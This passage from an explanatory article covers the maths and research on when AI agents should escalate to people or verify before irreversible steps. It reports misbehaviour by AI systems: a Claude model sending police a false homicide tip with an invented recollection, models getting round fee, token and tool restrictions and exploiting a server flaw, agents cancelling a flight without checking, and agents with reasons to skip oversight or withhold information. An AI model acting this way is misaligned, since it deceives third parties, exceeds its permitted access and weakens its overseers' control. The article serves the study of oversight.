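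Fine-tuning worked even better. DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that copy the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result is above 1. The trained model chose correctly 100% of the time in almost every test, including those about films, a topic that wasn't in the fine-tuning data.

But this task requires only reading a number and doing a short calculation. When DiSorbo and Ju removed the statistic, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

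The 84% figure overstates how well the model estimated its own accuracy, because a rough estimate is good enough at most cost ratios. If an error costs twice as much as a handover, an agent that is at least 50% accurate should always act. If an error costs fifty times as much, the agent should almost always hand over. An agent that assumed 80% accuracy for every case would choose correctly at both ratios without using any information about the case. At a ratio of four, where the right choice depends on whether the agent's true accuracy is above or below 75%, the trained model scored only 48–68%.

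So the training taught the model to apply the rule, which it also did on a new subject, but didn't teach it how likely it was to be right. That probability has to come from somewhere else, such as the recalibrated confidence that Ding and colleagues put in their prompts.

An estimate fitted to past cases can also fail on new ones. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other stations without retraining it, it was wrong on 34–83% of days, but the rule based on its confidence sent only 8–36% of them to a person. A separate check for unfamiliar data sent every day at every station to review. With a perfect reviewer, this policy had the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations. Reviewing every day protected against the model's errors, but it meant the model no longer saved any work.

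### Handing over partway through

So far we have assumed that the agent finishes its work before deciding whether to hand over. It could save effort by stopping as soon as it sees that it will probably fail. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) analyses this choice for a small language model that can pass a task to a larger one. The same calculation applies to handing over to a person, provided it includes the time they need to read the agent's unfinished work.

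The small model takes up to T steps. The penalties are κ for each step, γ for a handover to the larger model, and L for a wrong final answer. The larger model is right with probability q. The belief b is the estimated probability, after step t, that the small model's finished answer would be right. After each step, a map updates b using signs of uncertainty, such as how evenly the small model spreads probability over possible next words. The map is learned from past attempts because a model can be confident and wrong.

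Handing over now costs γ + (1 − q)L. Finishing the task alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The first two terms are the rule for a fallible person, where γ is the cost of the handover and L is the cost of an error. The last term is the cost of the remaining work, which shrinks as the agent proceeds. In Shaikh's main simulation, T = 40, κ = 0.002, γ = 0.15, L = 1 and q = 0.9. The threshold is 0.828 after the first step, falls to 0.79 halfway through and ends at 0.75.

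Shaikh calls this threshold myopic because it compares handing over now with never handing over. The agent can also work a little longer and then decide. Suppose b = 0.6, so finishing alone has an expected loss of 0.4, and handing over has a loss of 0.25. If one more step, with a loss of 0.002, would reveal whether the answer is going to be right, the agent could take that step and hand over only in the 40% of cases where it is going to fail. Its expected loss would be 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.102, plus the small loss from finishing the work when it is on track.

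Real steps reveal much less, but the same reasoning applies. The lowest expected cost from step t onward is

V_t(b) = min { γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[ V_{t+1}(b′) ] }

where b′ is the belief after the next step. At the last step, the agent chooses between handing over and submitting its answer, which costs (1 − b)L. Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold on b at each step, if the signals are independent once we know whether the answer will be right.

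That threshold can differ greatly from the myopic one. In the simulation, it stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for almost the whole task and jumps to 0.75 at the end. The agent gives up early only if it is nearly certain to fail, because another step uses so little compute. The total cost in the table below is the sum of the penalties for compute and wrong answers.

| Policy | Handed over | Right answers | Compute cost | Total cost |
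|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Myopic threshold | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Best policy | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The small model starts with a 60% chance of success, well below the first myopic threshold, so the myopic policy hands over 62% of tasks after a single step. A constant threshold, tuned by trial and error, had a total cost of 0.153, almost as low as the best policy's. Most of the gain therefore comes from not handing tasks over too soon, and the exact schedule of thresholds adds little.

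The best threshold doesn't always rise over time. A small penalty per step favours waiting for evidence, but when the penalty is ten times as large, the threshold is close to 1 for the first twenty steps, so the agent hands over almost immediately. The threshold then falls to about 0.20 near step 37 before rising again.

Confident errors undermine any of these thresholds. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over less often, down from 47% of the time to 37%, even though its belief had become less reliable.

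Shaikh also tested two real models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed 37% of tasks to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Together the two models solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone. A policy that finished every answer before deciding needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone to solve 75%.

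This comparison counts text from both models equally, although the larger model costs more to run. By that measure, using the larger model for everything would probably have been even better, since it solves more tasks and its answers are likely to be about as long. The test supports stopping early over stopping late, but it doesn't show how much money either policy saves. It also doesn't test the best policy, because the threshold was constant.

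The larger model solved about 96% of the tasks the small model solved, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model failed. A rule that assumes q = 80.9% for every task therefore overvalues handing over a task that the small model will almost surely fail. People may also struggle with the cases that are hardest for the agent.

### Before a step that can't be undone

Delaying a handover does little harm in Shaikh's model because each step only produces text, but an agent that books travel or moves money can do harm in the meantime. An irreversible action is like the last step in the simulation, since a later handover can't prevent the harm. The agent can use a low threshold while it reads and checks, but it should apply the full threshold, q − γ/L, just before it acts.

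Current agents often misjudge when to hold back. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, and the agent should complete one and hold back on the other. Refusing and asking for clarification both counted as holding back, so the test covers more than handing decisions to a person. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

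Being good at completing tasks did little to help a model hold back. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Four models solved 75–89% of tasks when given complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask for it.

The models in Liu and colleagues' test were also no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of those that only required a report. An agent that is unsure whether to stop should stop more readily when an error would have worse consequences, which these models didn't do. Equal rates wouldn't be a fault in a perfect agent, since it would hold back on all the tasks in both groups.

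In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 74% of failures on tasks where the problem came to light during the work, the agent carried on after receiving a tool result that revealed the problem, so missing information doesn't explain most of these failures.

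## Can a cost-benefit rule be trusted to make agents consult people?

An agent that follows a cost-benefit rule will consult a person only when, by its own estimate, doing so is worthwhile. Some researchers find this encouraging for safety, because an agent that follows such a rule and is unsure what people want has its own reason to let them stop it.

### The off switch as a source of information

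*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the argument as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once amounts to disabling the off switch, because it takes away the person's chance to intervene.

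The robot's goal is to do well by the person. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot's gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is the value of perfect information for a choice between U and 0. It is never negative, for the same reason that free information never lowers expected reward in Good's theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this comparison. The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

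For deleting the folder, U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, so the gain is 9, the same as the value of a perfect check.

### A person who sometimes errs

If the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 8.05, so the robot should still wait.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a person who allows an action with probability

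π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one about once in 22,000 times. Waiting is then worth 6.6, and nearly all of the loss comes from vetoes of good actions.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting has a simple form:

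σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choice depends strongly on U. The second term is the loss the overrides would cause if they were unrelated to U, as when lightning cuts the power.

The gain from waiting shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the person is perfectly rational, a robot that expects an action to be worth 10, with a standard deviation of 10, gains 0.83 by waiting. With a standard deviation of 5, it gains 0.04.

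A robot can have good reason to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But a robot that is too confident in its own judgment will also ignore competent adults.

### An agent that is too sure

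An agent that is wrongly 99.9% sure of success undervalues a person's veto, just as it undervalued the folder check, so it will skip consultations it should make. The problem is worse when the person can make mistakes. The table shows how much an agent with the folder's payoffs expects to gain from a free consultation.

| Agent's confidence | Person never errs | Person errs 2% of the time | Person errs 5% of the time |
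|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 8.62 | 8.05 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

The agent in the last row expects consulting someone who is right 95% of the time to do harm, so it would refuse even if the consultation cost were zero. If its true chance of success is 90%, acting alone earns −1 and consulting earns 8.05. Lowering the consultation cost can't correct this kind of error.

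A robot that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that has to estimate a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

A designer might therefore want to make an agent less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's reason to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. The argument for trusting a cost-benefit rule thus depends on the agent being well calibrated, and the language models that DiSorbo and Ju tested were overconfident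 in about two-thirds of conditions.

It also depends on the robot having no source of information about U other than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide whether to act.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an agent may do better by not consulting the person, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

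In their main example, an agent has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

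If the agent always asks, its question reveals nothing about the code. A user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running it and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under the best policy, the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still agrees to run the code only with version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The agent will sometimes run code that the user would have known to refuse, but the loss is at most 1.

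Here the agent could tell the user which type of code it has. The user could then refuse both bad combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring to the person is one of the best policies. But real agents may have read thousands of files, and a partial summary doesn't always help. In some games, adding one more possible message makes the agent switch from always asking to almost never asking.

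Giving the person more information can also lead the agent to ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent should always ask if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, for an average payoff of 1. If the user knows the full number, the agent should run one of the two types of code without asking, for an average of 1.33. Both players are better off with the full number, so asking less isn't a fault in itself. But a rule that maximizes payoff doesn't guarantee any particular amount of human control.

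More worryingly, if a user doesn't draw conclusions from the fact that the agent is asking, more information can make the user's decisions worse on average. An agent that controls what the user sees could then have a reason to withhold some information, even though it shares the user's goals.

Garber and colleagues assume throughout that consulting is free. They cite 2022 work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the original game's main results need this assumption. If a question costs c, an agent that is nearly sure has no reason to ask it.

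### Harm that falls on other people

Even a well-calibrated agent with a well-informed user may consult too little if its reward leaves out some of the people it can hurt. Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of success. Success is worth 10 to the user, while failure does 5 of harm to the user and 95 to strangers. An agent that counts only the user's interests expects 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 from acting and values a veto at 0.5. If asking reduces its reward by 2, it acts without asking. An agent that counts everyone's interests expects 9 − 10 = −1 from acting and values a veto at 9, so it would ask.

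Training can create this error if it penalizes the agent for using human time. Every question then lowers the agent's score, while harm to a stranger lowers it only if someone notices and records it. As a result, the agent learns to estimate the drawbacks of asking much more accurately than those of not asking.

Asking the user may not protect other people, since a selfish user would approve an action that harms only strangers. The off-switch game can avoid this problem by assuming that its one human represents everyone whose interests matter, but a software agent usually answers to one customer, who may not represent everyone affected.

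Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that the company's Claude models took during tests and internal work but should not have. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip.

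The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

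Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. But the people a false tip could have harmed, such as detectives and the victim's family, had no part in the test. A cost-benefit rule would have protected them only if someone had assigned a value to their time and distress in advance. The incident doesn't show whether the model weighed any costs.

### Asking for help when a mistake would be permanent

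These problems all arise because the agent's own estimates determine whether it consults anyone. One alternative is for the agent to stop weighing whether asking is worthwhile when a mistake would be permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical program. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do.

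The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which can be any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities because it has to survive every round. Ordinary learning methods are designed to achieve a small average loss, which is too weak a standard here. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

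Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds with the mentor's:

regret = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

where μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y is safe in situation x. They want this gap to shrink to zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks to shrink to zero, so that it eventually works almost alone.

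Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help at a rate that falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. A better guarantee requires further assumptions about the mentor.

The main assumption is "local generalization", that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If x and x′ are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of safety by at most L · d, for some constant L. With L = 0.1 and d = 0.02, this adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

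The agent also has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if some learner could identify the right policy after a limited number of mistakes, even if an adversary chose the situations. A weaker limit on complexity is enough if the situations are spread out instead of concentrated on a few difficult points. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor both go to zero.

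The algorithm neither observes the payoffs nor uses them to decide what to do, so the same guarantee holds for every pattern of risks that satisfies local generalization. An agent that badly underestimates the harm from a mistake will ask just as often as one that estimates it correctly, which isn't true under any rule based on (1 − p) times that harm.

The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too. It also applies only over long runs, and the agent may have to ask often at first. The similarity assumption can fail if the agent's description of a situation omits a relevant detail. For example, two power units may look identical to the agent when only one is carrying current, and advice that is safe for one may wreck the other.

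### Checks before irreversible actions

That difference between live and dead equipment is central to a design for robots that maintain an uncrewed Moon base, described in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) proposes the robot's plans. Huang, Wei and colleagues assume that any proposal may be wrong, so a separate program, the executor, decides whether each step may run.

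The executor keeps a list of facts and marks each as true, false or undecided. Only trusted survey data and physical measurements can change a mark. The base's inventory record and the model's own statements can suggest what to try, but they never count as knowledge. The rule for running a step depends on whether the robot could undo it:

- A reversible step may run unless the executor knows that one of its preconditions is false.
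- An irreversible step may run only if the executor has verified every precondition.

If an irreversible step has undecided preconditions, the executor finds the lowest-cost set of observations that would settle them all before their deadlines, and makes those observations first. If no such set exists, the robot stops and waits. Cost therefore affects only the choice of observations, and the robot never skips the check because of it.

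In one mission, a power unit has failed and the spare part on record turns out to be unusable. The only working parts are inside a second unit that is switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The robot needs permission from Earth to do this. Getting permission takes 308.5 seconds and Earth sets 925 seconds after the mission starts, so the robot must send the request within the first 616.5 seconds. While it waits, it can take the broken part out of the first unit, because it could put that part back.

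Huang and colleagues prove that if the measurements are correct, no irreversible step runs on a false precondition, whatever the model outputs and however many errors the inventory contains. They tested the design in simulation against two older rules: acting on unverified assumptions throughout, and verifying the preconditions of every step.

| | Acts on assumptions | Verifies only before irreversible steps | Verifies before every step |
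|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a hazardous action | 7% | none in 21,000 | – |
| Median time, relative to the fastest run | – | 1.10 | 1.50 |

The zero follows from the proof because the measurements in these trials were correct. It confirms that the program works as intended, but it is little evidence of how often a robot's sensors give wrong readings in practice. The mission times are more informative. Checking everything lengthened missions by about half, while checking only the irreversible steps lengthened them by about a tenth.

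The robot stayed safe without refusing to work. It completed 20 of 21 runs with unexpected faults, while conventional procedures written before the mission completed none.

### What fixed checks cost

One objection to a fixed rule is that it requires unnecessary checks. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that a folder is unused, and a perfect check reduces its return by 2. If its confidence is accurate, checking first lowers its expected return from 9.89 to 7.99, a loss of 1.9. If its true chance of being right is only 90%, checking raises its expected return from −1 to 7. A mandatory check therefore raises the average return if the agent is overconfident to this degree in more than about 19% of such cases.

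If a wrong deletion loses 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even share falls to about 1%. Few designers could be sure that an agent is badly overconfident in fewer than 1% of cases, so a fixed check makes sense at those stakes, though often not at low ones. This is still a cost-benefit calculation, but the designer makes it in advance, using evidence about how often the agent is wrong rather than the agent's confidence in the case at hand.

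A second objection is that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. An unread approval doesn't depend on U, so it carries no more information about U than the lightning does. With the folder's payoffs and a true chance of success of 90%, the agent's average payoff is 9 if the person reads every request, before counting the time spent. It falls to 4 if the person reads half and approves the rest unread, and to 0 if the person reads only one in ten, the same as if the agent had left every folder alone.

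The burden on reviewers is a strong argument against asking about everything, but a weaker one against asking only about irreversible steps. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and can't undo four of them. At two minutes each, reviewing all 200 would take more than six and a half hours, while reviewing the four would take eight minutes. A person is also far more likely to read four requests than 200.

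Many checks don't need a person. The lunar robot can read its equipment's status without using mission time and identify a part from its serial plate in 5.7 seconds. It contacts Earth only for permission, which no sensor can provide. A software agent could likewise confirm by itself that a backup exists, and ask its user only whether the files still matter. However, the robot's figure of 1.10 counts only mission time, so it leaves out the attention of whoever answers on Earth.

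Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. Huang and colleagues' robot has only two kinds, removing a part from a live unit and handing over cargo. An agent on the open web has far more, and a list of forbidden acts will probably miss some. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude's instructions in the Philadelphia test banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A rule covering anything the agent couldn't undo would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped many harmless form submissions.

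A fixed check protects nobody if the agent can get around it. In two of the four categories in Anthropic's report, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data behind a token or a fee in one, and got past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages in the other. The fee is literally the price of an observation, and a rule that weighs the cost c against the value of looking does not constrain an agent that finds a way to look without paying.

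Huang and colleagues guard against this by giving the executor sole control over irreversible steps, so the model can propose one but can't carry it out. That separation is harder to maintain for software agents because the barrier is itself software. In a third category in Anthropic's report, a basic flaw is used to run commands on a server. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic has responded with a much blunter fixed rule, cutting off live internet access for all its internal tests. The restriction will stay until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, it also rules out tests in which the model would have done nothing wrong.
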